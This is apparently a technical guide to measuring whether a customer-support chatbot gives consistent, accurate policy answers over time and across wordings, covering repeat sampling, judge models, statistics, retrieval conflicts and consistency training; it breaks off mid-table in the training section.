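Every test run should use the live bot's normal settings. Hydari and Iqbal recommend runs at temperature zero for diagnosis, but those runs don't show what customers experience.

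The time of day may matter too. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term trend in its scores, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers let answer quality drop when their servers are busy, but couldn't check this. The study used one problem and an old model, so a current support bot may show no such rhythm. Still, a tester who compares a Monday morning with a Saturday night could mistake a weekly cycle for drift. It is safer to compare the same hour and weekday, and to add a few sets of runs at other times to see whether they differ.

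*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, a 2026 test of whether models admit that a task has no solution, had too few repeats to explain a drop in one model's result. In a retest, Claude Opus 5's result fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs. The paper concludes that the data can't show whether the model had changed or simply varied more than those three runs had revealed. The Markup's reporters had the same difficulty with New York's MyCity chatbot.

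### Telling drift from repeat noise

Suppose the shop's policy stays the same and a tester asks four questions 20 times each on 1 June and again on 29 June. The counts are invented:

| Test item and correct answer | 1 June | 29 June | Agreement within a date | Agreement across dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened kettle, day 26: refund | 20 right | 20 right | 100% | 100% |
| Opened headset, day 20: no refund | 14 right, 6 wrong | 13 right, 7 wrong | 54% | 56% |
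| Headset bought with a gift card, day 10: store credit | 20 right | 3 right, 17 "cash refund" | 87% | 15% |
| Faulty kettle, six months: repair or refund | 18 right, 2 "neither" | 15 right, 5 "neither" | 71% | 70% |

Agreement within a date is the share of all pairs of answers from the same day that match, averaged over the two days. Agreement across dates pairs each June 1 answer with each June 29 answer. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, use this kind of comparison for different AI search engines, and it works just as well for dates:

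gap = average agreement within each date − agreement across dates

Answers to the headset question vary a lot between repeats but show no sign of drift, because two answers from different dates match about as often as two from the same date. For the gift-card question, answers from different dates match 72 percentage points less often than answers from the same date. The bot has started to promise cash instead of store credit, and the tester should check the log for what changed in June.

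The faulty kettle results are harder to interpret. Wrong answers rose from two to five, but the gap is less than one point. For questions with two possible answers, the gap is roughly the square of the change in the share of right answers, so small shifts barely affect it. The tester can instead shuffle all 40 answers and deal them into two random piles of 20. The piles will differ by at least three wrong answers about 41% of the time, so this change could easily be due to chance. Collecting a third block of answers would be more useful than debating the first two.

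Asking each question only once per version doesn't work nearly as well. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. If a tester applied this statistic to single yes-or-no answers, the bot that is right nine times in ten would appear to change on 18% of questions even if nobody had touched it. The statistic also records only the type of outcome, such as answering or escalating, so it would miss the gift-card error. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends scoring correctness as well.

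Żatuchin, who works for the brand-monitoring company Rankfor.AI, has published a test with almost exactly this design. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), he sent Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 54 questions about business software, three times per block, between September and November 2026. For each question he checked whether the answers named each of four brands, which gave 216 combinations. A combination counted as settled if all three answers named the brand or none did:

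| Time between blocks | Settled in the earlier block | Unchanged | Partly changed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 197 | 192 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 days | 202 | 193 | 9 | 0 |
| 22 days | 201 | 190 | 11 | 0 |

These answers were very stable. Some of the partial changes are probably random variation between repeats, since three answers can agree by chance. However, the model rarely searched the web in these blocks, so its answers rarely depended on documents that could change. A support bot that reads a growing collection of help pages could drift more. A baseline for one model also doesn't carry over to another. When Żatuchin used Pro's earlier answers to forecast those of the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, the squared error was about three times as high as for Pro.

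### How often repeated answers changed

The best-known repeat-question study didn't involve a support bot. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from business research articles and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They sent each prompt ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025:

| Ten answers to the same prompt | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
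|---|---|---|
| All right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

In 2025, ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, according to the journal paper. SciTechDaily reported that it was consistent in only about 73% of cases, but that figure leaves out the hypotheses ChatGPT got wrong all ten times.

Even 86.8% may make the model look better than it is, because it tended to call everything true. It correctly judged only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. It is also unclear from the paper whether each repeat started a new chat. On the other hand, the model had to guess at research findings, whereas a support bot can normally look up the rule. The improvement between the two years came with a new model, so it doesn't show how much a single model changes over time.

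Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July, 50 times each for Germany and the United States, and collected 60,000 responses. Each prompt called for a list, and two answers to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. The time between two requests made no difference, so changes over the collection period don't explain the disagreement. Differences in sources explain only part of it, since ChatGPT's lists still differed when it had used the same search query and cited the same sites.

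Many of those prompts, such as a request for board games, had several good answers, while a refund question should have only one. Prompts with objective answers were more stable. But about two thirds of the variation in stability came from the individual prompt, and less than 5% came from the topic, engine and country combined. So a company whose bot answers refund questions consistently can't assume it will do the same for cancellation fees.

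Models can be much more consistent when they choose from fixed answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer two survey questions as simulated respondents, ten times at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77.

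Answers vary much more when the task is open-ended. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the main themes in the same 1,000 pieces of customer-support feedback. On average, 76.5% of the themes in one run had no match in another. A yes-or-no refund decision is more like the survey questions, but an answer that also has to list every condition and exception can vary in more ways.

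### Which variation predicted errors in 1,140 runs

Support bots can also vary in which tools they use. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, at a temperature of 1. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation began with the model.

He compared the runs in two ways. One score measures whether two runs used the same tools in the same order:

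tool similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other / length of the longer list)

Suppose one session looks up the order and then searches the policy, while another only searches the policy. Their lists of tool calls have lengths two and one and differ by one edit, so their similarity is 0.5. The other score measures the overlap in arguments, which are the details the model gave each tool, such as a name or a date. The average scores were 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments.

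Models made more errors on tasks where the tools they used varied more between runs. When a model's tool similarity on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Hard or unclear tasks may cause both the variation and the errors, so forcing a bot to use the same tools wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps.

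Variation in arguments was not significantly linked to errors. Many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. That result shouldn't reassure a shop whose bot issues refunds, because the refund amount is also an argument and none of the 19 tasks involved a refund. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

Yagubyan advises developers to test tool calls instead of text, since fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. Requiring an exact match is certainly too strict, but testing tool calls instead doesn't work for policy answers, because a chatbot can make identical tool calls in two sessions and still give the kettle's owner opposite answers.

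## Comparing the answers and computing the scores

To check whether the chatbot gave a hundred customers the same rule, a tester has to compare the meaning of its replies, regardless of wording. The simplest way is to reduce each reply to a short record and compare the records.

### Turning a reply into an answer record

An answer record has fixed fields, such as the decision, the amount, the deadline and the conditions. Here are six possible replies to the owner of the opened headset, which arrived 20 days ago and has a 14-day limit:

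| Reply | Decision | Deadline | Condition | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, opened headsets can only come back within 14 days of delivery, so we can't refund it." | No | 14 days from delivery | None | |
| "I'm afraid it's probably too late for a refund." | No | Not stated | None | Hedged |
| "Opened headsets have a 14-day return window." | Not stated | 14 days, start not stated | None | Rule only |
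| "Yes, as long as you have the receipt." | Yes | Not stated | Receipt | |
| "Is there anything wrong with it?" | None yet | Not stated | None | Question |
| "You'll need to ask a manager about that." | Ask a manager | Not stated | None | Hand-off |

The tester should write the coding rules before reading any answers. A good rule for hedged answers is to ask what a reasonable customer would do next. Most people would give up after "probably too late", so the tester codes that answer as "no" and notes the hedge. "You might still be able to return it" doesn't settle whether the customer can return the item, so the tester codes it as "unclear".

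The third reply is a partial answer. A customer who counts the days will work out that no refund is due, but the tester should record the decision as "not stated" rather than infer a "no". The first two replies agree on the decision, and only one gives the deadline, so they differ in completeness but don't conflict. It makes sense to compute agreement on the decision and the amount first, and to report the other fields separately.

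If the bot asks a clarifying question, the simulated customer replies from its fact list, and the tester codes the decision that follows as the answer. The tester should also record the bot's question, because a needless one wastes the customer's time. For example, the bot doesn't need to ask whether the headset is faulty, because every valid wording of the customer's question already says nothing is wrong with it. If the bot changes its decision during the conversation, the tester should record both the first and last decisions. The scores below use the last one, since the customer leaves with it.

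The tester records hand-offs as a separate answer value. If the tester left them out, a bot that sent every difficult customer to a manager would look more consistent than it is.

A person can fill in a hundred records in an afternoon, but a test with thousands of replies needs a language model to do it. That model shouldn't see the answer key, or it might fill in the correct deadline where the reply gave none. A program should reject any record with a missing or invalid field. Lau (2026) found in *Same Input, Different Scores* that models asked to rate answers sometimes didn't follow the required format, which led to miscalculated or invalid scores.

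### Word overlap, entailment models and judge models

Most published studies skip the record and compare whole replies. The simplest method is to count shared words, but it can score equivalent answers as different and contradictory answers as similar. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "Poland" and "The early Polish state", which mean the same thing in context but share no words. "You can return the headset for a refund" and "You cannot return the headset for a refund" contradict each other but share seven of their eight words.

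The scoring method can greatly change the result. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, scored the same replies to reworded questions in two ways. On a set of questions that call for long explanations, word overlap gave a consistency of 8.6 out of 100, while a judge model gave 62.8. On another set, the scores were 14.2 and 53.2. These figures don't establish that the judge was right, but they do show that consistency scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

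A program can measure how similar two replies are by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that many bots also use for retrieval. But contradictory replies are often about the same thing, so they can score as similar. In *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared two pieces of advice about a slow server. One said to reboot it first and the other said not to reboot it immediately. Their similarity was 0.74, the same as for two replies that both recommended a reboot. These are single examples and don't establish an error rate, but a reply granting a refund and one refusing it could easily score as similar too.

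An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. Two replies mean the same thing if each follows from the other. The test has to run both ways because "no refund is due" follows from "no refund is due, since the 14 days are over", but the reverse isn't true. Entailment models and embeddings can give very different results. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reported that models' answers had over 99% embedding similarity with reference summaries, but an entailment model classified only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers as having an entailment relation with those summaries.

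Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, asked three volunteers to label pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent, then measured how well automatic scores correlated with the labels. The correlation was 0.73 for entailment, 0.55 for a classifier that detects paraphrases, and 0.26 for word overlap. The answers came from text-davinci-003, a very old OpenAI model, but the ranking is plausible. *SePer* (2025) also reports that entailment matched human labels much better than word matching did, and nearly as well as GPT-4 did.

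A judge model is the most flexible option because it can follow instructions about what counts as a difference. Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, built one to compare two replies to the same cloud-computing customer. Its instructions list five things to check, including whether the replies agree on product rules such as refund policies and whether they ask the customer for the same information. In one case, a customer asked whether a single index could be audited. The human expert replied with a clarifying question, while the bot said it was impossible. A smaller, cheaper model rated the replies as consistent because they shared so many words, but the judge detected that only the bot had answered the customer's question.

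For policy answers, I think having a model fill in a record for each reply is better than having a judge compare replies in pairs. With 100 replies, the judge would have to make 4,950 comparisons, while the model would have to read only 100 replies. Pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent, matching answer A with B and B with C but not A with C. Once the fields are filled in, exact matching is enough. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with a small entailment model, every method that relied on agreement between answers did worse, by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

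### Checking the judge against human labels

Whichever job the language model does, someone has to find out how often it is wrong. Ma and colleagues checked their judge against 152 labels from human experts and found that it matched 139 of them, or 91.45%. Some of those matches could be luck. The experts gave 91 positive labels and 61 negative ones, so a judge that guessed in the same proportions would be right about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

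kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9145 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.82

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing, so this is a good result. But it applies to cloud support tickets, so a shop would need labels for its own replies.

Judge errors also push a reported accuracy in a predictable direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from two rates: the share of right answers that the judge accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (r). If the true accuracy is t, the judge will on average report

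reported accuracy = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − r)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. A bot that is right 88% of the time will appear to score 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 86%. A bot that is right only 60% of the time will appear to score 65%. The judge makes the good bot look worse and the bad one look better, and shrinks the gap between them from 28 points to 21. Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

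corrected accuracy = (reported accuracy + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

For the first bot that is (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.88, as it should be.

In practice the tester has to estimate a and r from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If people marked all 100 answers, the 95% interval around 88% would be about ±6 points. If the judge above marked them instead, with its two rates estimated from 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues would give about ±12 points. Having people mark everything would therefore be better for a test of only 100 answers, and a judge becomes worthwhile when there are thousands.

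Labels from one bot's replies may not be valid for another bot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as a + r − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. If a tester corrects both models' results with labels from only one of them, the worse model can appear better, as it did in one case Fiedler found. A company that changes the model behind its bot should therefore have people label some of the new replies before it compares the two versions.

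### When the judge gives different scores to the same answer

A judge is also a language model, so its verdicts vary for the same reasons as the bot's answers. Lau took real questions and answers from a company's chatbot and had five models rate the relevance, accuracy and completeness of each answer from 0 to 1. Each model rated every answer ten times at each of two temperatures. Scores varied between runs even at temperature zero, and completeness scores generally varied most. At a temperature of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a few answers an accuracy of 1 in some runs and 0 in others.

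Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation for OpenAI's models but made little difference for Anthropic's. The paper concludes that no model was fully deterministic, although it reports that Gemini's average spread fell to zero.

The models disagreed partly because the criteria were vague. In one answer, the chatbot explained why it couldn't supply a diagram. Gemini rated this answer complete, while an OpenAI model gave it half marks for not suggesting an alternative. Both scores are reasonable. Asking a judge only whether the reply gives a deadline, and which one, leaves much less room for interpretation.

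In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models judge which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on the same question. At temperature zero, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the most common verdict in five of 20 cases. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so deciding whether a reply grants a refund should be easier.

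Noisy scores can still put answers in the right order. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) repeated a judge's scores five times and found an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The average scores ranked the answers about equally well at both settings. This doesn't help much when counting refunds, because each count depends on a single verdict.

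Lau argues that a judge that is always wrong in the same way can still count as reliable, since people can learn to disregard it. They can do so only if they know the judge is wrong, which they can't learn by running it repeatedly. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models rate 300 answers three times each. One gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with those of human raters and averaged 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The nine human raters agreed closely with each other, so the discrepancy came from the judge.

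### Scoring 100 answers to one question

Suppose a tester asks about the headset in five wordings: the original, one in lay terms, one with a different word order, one with typing errors and one leading question. Each of the four simulated customers uses each wording in five separate sessions, for a total of 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 sessions. Suppose the chatbot answers "no" in 88 sessions, "yes" in nine and "ask a manager" in three.

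| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88 right answers / 100 | 88% |
| Departures from the most common answer | 1 − 88/100 | 12% |
| Pairwise agreement | 3,867 matching pairs / 4,950 pairs | 78.1% |

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match. An answer that appears n times forms n(n − 1)/2 matching pairs, so the 88 "no" answers form 3,828, the nine "yes" answers form 36 and the three hand-offs form 3. Together these are 3,867 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 78.1%, so two customers chosen at random from this test would get different answers 21.9% of the time. That is much higher than the 12% of answers that were not "no", because each of those 12 answers conflicts with all 88 "no" answers.

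Accuracy is the only one of these scores that depends on the answer key. If 88 customers had heard "yes" and nine had heard "no", accuracy would be 9%, but the other two scores would be the same. If the policy allows the bot to refer this question to a manager, the hand-offs count as correct and accuracy rises to 91%, while agreement stays at 78.1%.

The departure rate is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure how the unusual answers differ from each other. Suppose 50 of a hotel's 100 customers hear the correct $40 fee. If the other 50 all hear $25, pairwise agreement is 49.5%. If they hear 50 different wrong fees, it drops to 24.7%. The departure rate is 50% in both cases. Unlike outcome consistency, pairwise agreement also detects when two wrong answers conflict.

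Because most answers match, coding errors can distort the agreement score a lot. If the tester misreads one "no" as a "yes", agreement falls from 78.1% to 76.5%. It is therefore worth having a person read all 12 unusual replies, and a sample of the 88 usual ones in case some contain a "yes" that the model missed.

For a refund, the tester can also measure the disagreement in dollars. Suppose the headset costs $60. In 792 (9 × 88) of the 4,950 pairs, or 16%, one customer gets $60 and the other is refused. The average gap between two customers is $9.60, leaving aside the hand-offs, whose outcomes are not yet known.

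### Where the nine "yes" answers came from

The scores above don't depend on which sessions produced the nine wrong answers, but the explanation does. Compare two possibilities:

- All nine follow the leading question, "I can still return it for a refund, right?" They make up nine of its 20 answers and involve all four customers.
- The nine are spread out. No wording produces more than two of them, and no combination of wording and customer produces more than one.

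If the wrong answers come from leading questions, the effect on real customers depends on how many of them ask such questions. About 2% of customers will get a wrong "yes" if 5% ask leading questions, and more than 22% will if half do. If the wrong answers are spread evenly across phrasings, about 9% of customers will get a wrong "yes" however they ask.

As in the test for drift, the tester has to subtract the repeat noise before blaming the wording:

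wording effect = disagreement when only the wording differs − disagreement when nothing differs

The customer effect works the same way. In both cases below, the customer who wants the reason got all three "ask a manager" answers, each after a different wording.

| Pairs of sessions | Number of pairs | Disagreement if all nine follow the leading question | Disagreement if the nine are spread out |
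|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, same customer | 200 | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Different wording, same customer | 1,000 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Same wording, different customer | 750 | 16.0% | 22.1% |
| Both different | 3,000 | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 21.9% | 21.9% |

When the wrong answers are spread out, changing the wording or the customer causes no more disagreement than repeating the same question. The effects come out slightly negative (21.6 − 24.0 = −2.4 points for wording), which can happen by chance. A tester who asked each combination only once would see wordings disagree about 22% of the time and might spend weeks rewriting prompts unnecessarily.

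When all nine wrong "yes" answers follow the leading question, the wording effect is 4.8 points. That seems small for such an obvious pattern because it is an average over ten pairs of wordings, and only four of those pairs include the leading question. The tester should therefore also look at each wording separately. The leading question got nine wrong answers out of 20, and the other wordings got none out of 80. If you dealt the 100 answers at random into five piles of 20, all nine wrong answers would land in the same pile about once in 2.3 million deals.

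Even then, the leading question doesn't reliably produce a "yes". Two identical sessions with that wording disagree 60% of the time, so the wording changes a fairly consistent refusal into a nearly random answer.

The hand-offs are weaker evidence. All three went to the customer who wants the reason, and *PersonaChatBench* also found that this customer was far more likely to end up with a manager. But if the answers were assigned to the four customers at random, all three hand-offs would go to a single customer about 6% of the time. More sessions with the customer who wants the reason would show whether the pattern holds.

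### How many times to ask

Five repeats are enough to estimate the noise across many combinations, but they easily miss a rare answer. If the bot gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − 0.95^n

| Sessions | Chance of seeing the 5% answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 59 | 95.1% |

A tester needs 59 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong answer that appears in 5% of sessions, and 299 if it appears in 1%. After 20 correct answers in a row, a wrong answer could still appear in up to 14% of sessions, at 95% confidence. After 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

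These numbers apply to real customers only if the test sessions resemble the ones those customers will have. If the bot goes wrong only after a leading question, running more sessions with the original wording will not reveal the error.

Comparing two wordings takes even more sessions. If one wording produces 5% wrong answers and another 15%, the tester needs about 140 sessions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 sessions per wording, the headset test can expose a dramatic failure like the one above, but not a moderate one.

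A company can't afford to run hundreds of sessions for every rule and every wording. It could start with 20 sessions per item, then run many more on the items whose answers vary or where a mistake would be expensive. The final estimate for those items should use only the new sessions, because some items will have been picked for variation that was partly chance, and including the first 20 sessions would make them look less consistent than they are. The same problem affects the list of worst items below.

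### From one question to the whole test

Suppose the test has 50 items with 20 answers each, and 90% of the 1,000 answers are right. If the tester treats them as 1,000 independent results, the 95% interval is about ±2 percentage points, which can be far too narrow. If the bot is always right on 45 items and always wrong on five, the repeats add no information, so the test has only 50 independent results and the interval is about ±8 points.

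A bootstrap that resamples whole items handles this without any special formula:

1. Draw 50 items at random from the 50 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 answers to each item drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

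Fiedler makes the same point more generally, saying that the unit of resampling has to match the design of the test. When two bots answer the same questions, the tester should resample each question together with both bots' answers, because a question that is hard for one bot is probably hard for the other. If a judge marked the answers, the tester should resample the human labels too.

The interval shows how much the score might change if the test used other questions of the same kind. If the 50 items already cover every rule the company cares about, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and the tester should resample sessions within each item instead.

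An average over items also has to give each one a weight. The three rules from the shop's priority list show how much this matters, with invented disagreement rates for the delivery charge and the installation:

| Rule | Customers a month | Amount at stake | Customers × amount | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery charge | 3,000 | $5 | $15,000 | 2% |
| Opened items | 900 | $60 | $54,000 | 21.9% |
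| Failed installation | 40 | $900 | $36,000 | 4% |

The unweighted average disagreement rate across the rules is 9.3%. Weighting each rule by the number of customers who ask about it gives 6.6%, which estimates how often two people asking about the same rule get different answers. Weighting by the money at stake gives 12.9%, because the rule with the most disagreement also involves the most money. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the lowest figure.

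Average agreement can hide an inconsistent item, however the items are weighted. If a bot gives perfectly consistent answers on 49 items and splits its answers evenly between "yes" and "no" on the fiftieth, its average agreement is still 98.9%. The same pattern appears in Yagubyan's data, where the judges' departure rates averaged about 14% but the typical question had a rate of only 4% to 6%. On one question, the most common verdict came up just 44% of the time. A report on a support bot should list the worst items next to the average, with the actual answers customers heard.

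Which item scores worst in a test depends partly on luck. If a bot is right 95% of the time on every one of 50 items, a test with 20 sessions per item still has about a 55% chance of including at least one item with four or more wrong answers. That item's accuracy would be 80% or less, even though the bot is no worse on it than on the others. Testing the lowest-scoring item again in new sessions will show whether the bot really has a problem with that rule.

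## Finding the cause of conflicting answers and reducing them

If the opened headset is still among the worst items after a second round of testing, the shop knows that customers get different answers, but not what to fix. Its documents may contradict each other, the search may fetch different passages for different wordings, or the model may write different answers from the same passages.

It makes sense to start with the easiest check, which is to look for conflicting documents. The tester then compares what the bot retrieved for each wording of the question. Next, the tester gives the bot the same documents for every wording. Finally, the tester repeats a single wording with those documents to see how much the answers still vary.

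### Conflicting documents

*ConflictRAG* (2026) points out that an ordinary retrieval system joins all the documents it finds and passes them to the model without flagging contradictions. In its example, a question about vitamin D retrieves both a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. The same problem would arise if an old help page, "Our 30-day money-back promise", still contradicted the shop's 14-day limit for opened headsets.

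A person can compare the clauses of a short policy, but 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for collections of that size. The paper defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A 14-day limit for headsets and a 30-day limit for kettles don't conflict, because no item falls under both.

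The program first adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers. It then finds the 25 clauses most likely to contradict each one, partly by having a model write a contradictory clause and searching for similar ones. A language model screens these pairs, and the program checks any pair it flags again, together with the five clauses on either side, because an exception often appears next to the rule it limits.

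On two sets of personnel policies and a set of contracts, the program's F1 score was between 0.84 and 0.92. F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of alarms that were real, and 1 is perfect. The researchers themselves wrote the contradictions in the personnel policies, which may have made them easier to find than natural ones. The program also found five real contradictions in published policies, three at a university and two at a US federal agency.

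*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) argues that how to handle a conflict depends on its type. If one page is out of date, the bot should use the newer one. If two pages answer different parts of the question, the bot should use both. If two current pages disagree, the owner of the policy has to choose between them.

### Separating the documents from the wording

Suppose the original headset question gets "no" in all 20 sessions, but the version asking for "my money back" gets "yes" in 12 of 20. The saved passages show that the chatbot retrieved only the terms for the first wording, but also retrieved the money-back page for the second. The sessions with wrong answers therefore differed from the original sessions in both wording and retrieved documents.

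To separate the two, the tester needs a copy of the bot in which saved passages replace the search. Each wording then runs with each set of documents, 20 times per combination. These are invented counts of wrong "yes" answers:

| Wording | Terms only | Terms and old help page |
|---|---|---|
| "return it for a refund" | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| "get my money back" | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Adding the old page produces 11 more wrong answers with either wording. Changing the wording produces only one more wrong answer with either set of documents, a difference that could easily be chance. The shop should remove the page. Rewriting the bot's instructions to explain what "money back" means would do little to reduce the errors.

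The 20 sessions in the bottom-right cell had the same message and the same documents, yet about half of all pairs of answers disagreed. A tester who had only repeated the question might have blamed random sampling and lowered the temperature, leaving the old page in place.

If the lay wording had still produced many wrong answers from the terms alone, the fault would lie in how the model reads the question or applies the rule. The tester can check account tools the same way, by supplying their saved results. Some models write their own search queries, so the tester may also need to check whether two sessions with identical wording retrieved the same passages. These checks require access to the bot's internals, which outsiders such as New York's auditors may not have.

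### How much disagreement came from retrieval

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, the study from Capital One and the University of Maryland, puts numbers on this split. Let p₀ be the original question, p₁ to pₙ its rewordings, and R(p) the set of documents that the search returns for wording p. The study defines three scores, each an average over all pairs of rewordings i and j:

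retrieval consistency = average of |R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|

end-to-end consistency = average of sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), where the model writes each reply y from that rewording's own documents

writing consistency = average of sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), where the model writes every reply from R(p₀)

The first formula divides the number of documents that both searches returned by the number that at least one returned. If two searches return five documents each and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. The function sim measures how similar two replies are. For the figures below, a judge model checked whether the two replies contained the same information.

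On Natural Questions, a set of general questions, the average overlap was only 38.9%. The judge marked 53.2% of reply pairs as agreeing when each wording used its own documents, and 68.2% when all wordings used the same ones. Using the same documents therefore removed 15 of the 46.8 percentage points of disagreement, or about a third. Random sampling can't explain the rest, because the model always picked the most probable token.

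The researchers also grouped the questions by how much their retrieved documents overlapped:

| Overlap between wordings | Share of questions | Agreement, own documents | Agreement, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% |

Answers to the questions with little overlap differed more because the wordings had brought back different documents. The last column barely changes, so these questions weren't simply harder to answer consistently.

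Accuracy hardly moved. The model got 58.8% of the reworded questions right with their own documents and 57.9% with the fixed ones.

These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answering general questions from Wikipedia. The study also tested a smaller Qwen model, but no support bots. The judge was instructed to mark two replies as inconsistent if they gave different information, so an extra detail could count as a disagreement even when a refund decision would have been the same. I would use the same method but not expect the same percentages.

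The company T-Tech reports quite a different result for a live support bot in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. The bot serves customers of a referral programme. Replacing its search results with the correct passages reduced the share of answers with unsupported claims or broken rules only from 8.3% to 8.2%. This test measured errors, not agreement between wordings, but it is a good reason to run the diagnosis before buying a better search engine.

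### Training a model to agree with itself

The Capital One and Maryland researchers also trained the model to be more consistent. Their method, Con-RAG, works like this:

1. A larger model writes six rewordings of a question.
2. The model in training writes four replies to each rewording, using the documents retrieved for it. Random sampling makes the replies differ, so each question yields 24 of them.
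3. A program rewards each reply for resembling the replies to the other five wordings. The full calculation takes 20 comparisons per reply, but the researchers sampled three to save time.
4. Training makes a reply more probable if its reward is above the average for its own wording, and less probable if it is below.

The program measures how similar replies are by word overlap because it is fast, although this method handles replies that differ only by a "not" poorly. On Natural Questions, a measure based on meaning gave almost the same judged agreement but used 37% more graphics-processor power. That test did not require either version to distinguish a granted refund from a refused one.

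After training, judged agreement on Natural Questions rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. On ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and accuracy from 74% to 78%. The study gives no error bars, so small changes in accuracy may not mean much. Using the same documents for every wording of a question had raised agreement on Natural Questions to 68.2%, more than the training did. A live bot can't do this so easily because it doesn't know which wording is the "original".

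The main weakness is that the reward doesn't depend on the truth. Suppose the model answers the headset question wrongly three times out of four with every wording. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that two replies have a similarity of 1 if their decisions match and 0 if they don't:

| Reply | Matches among the 20 replies to other wordings | Reward | Reward with a point for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
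| "Yes" (wrong) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "No" (right) | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

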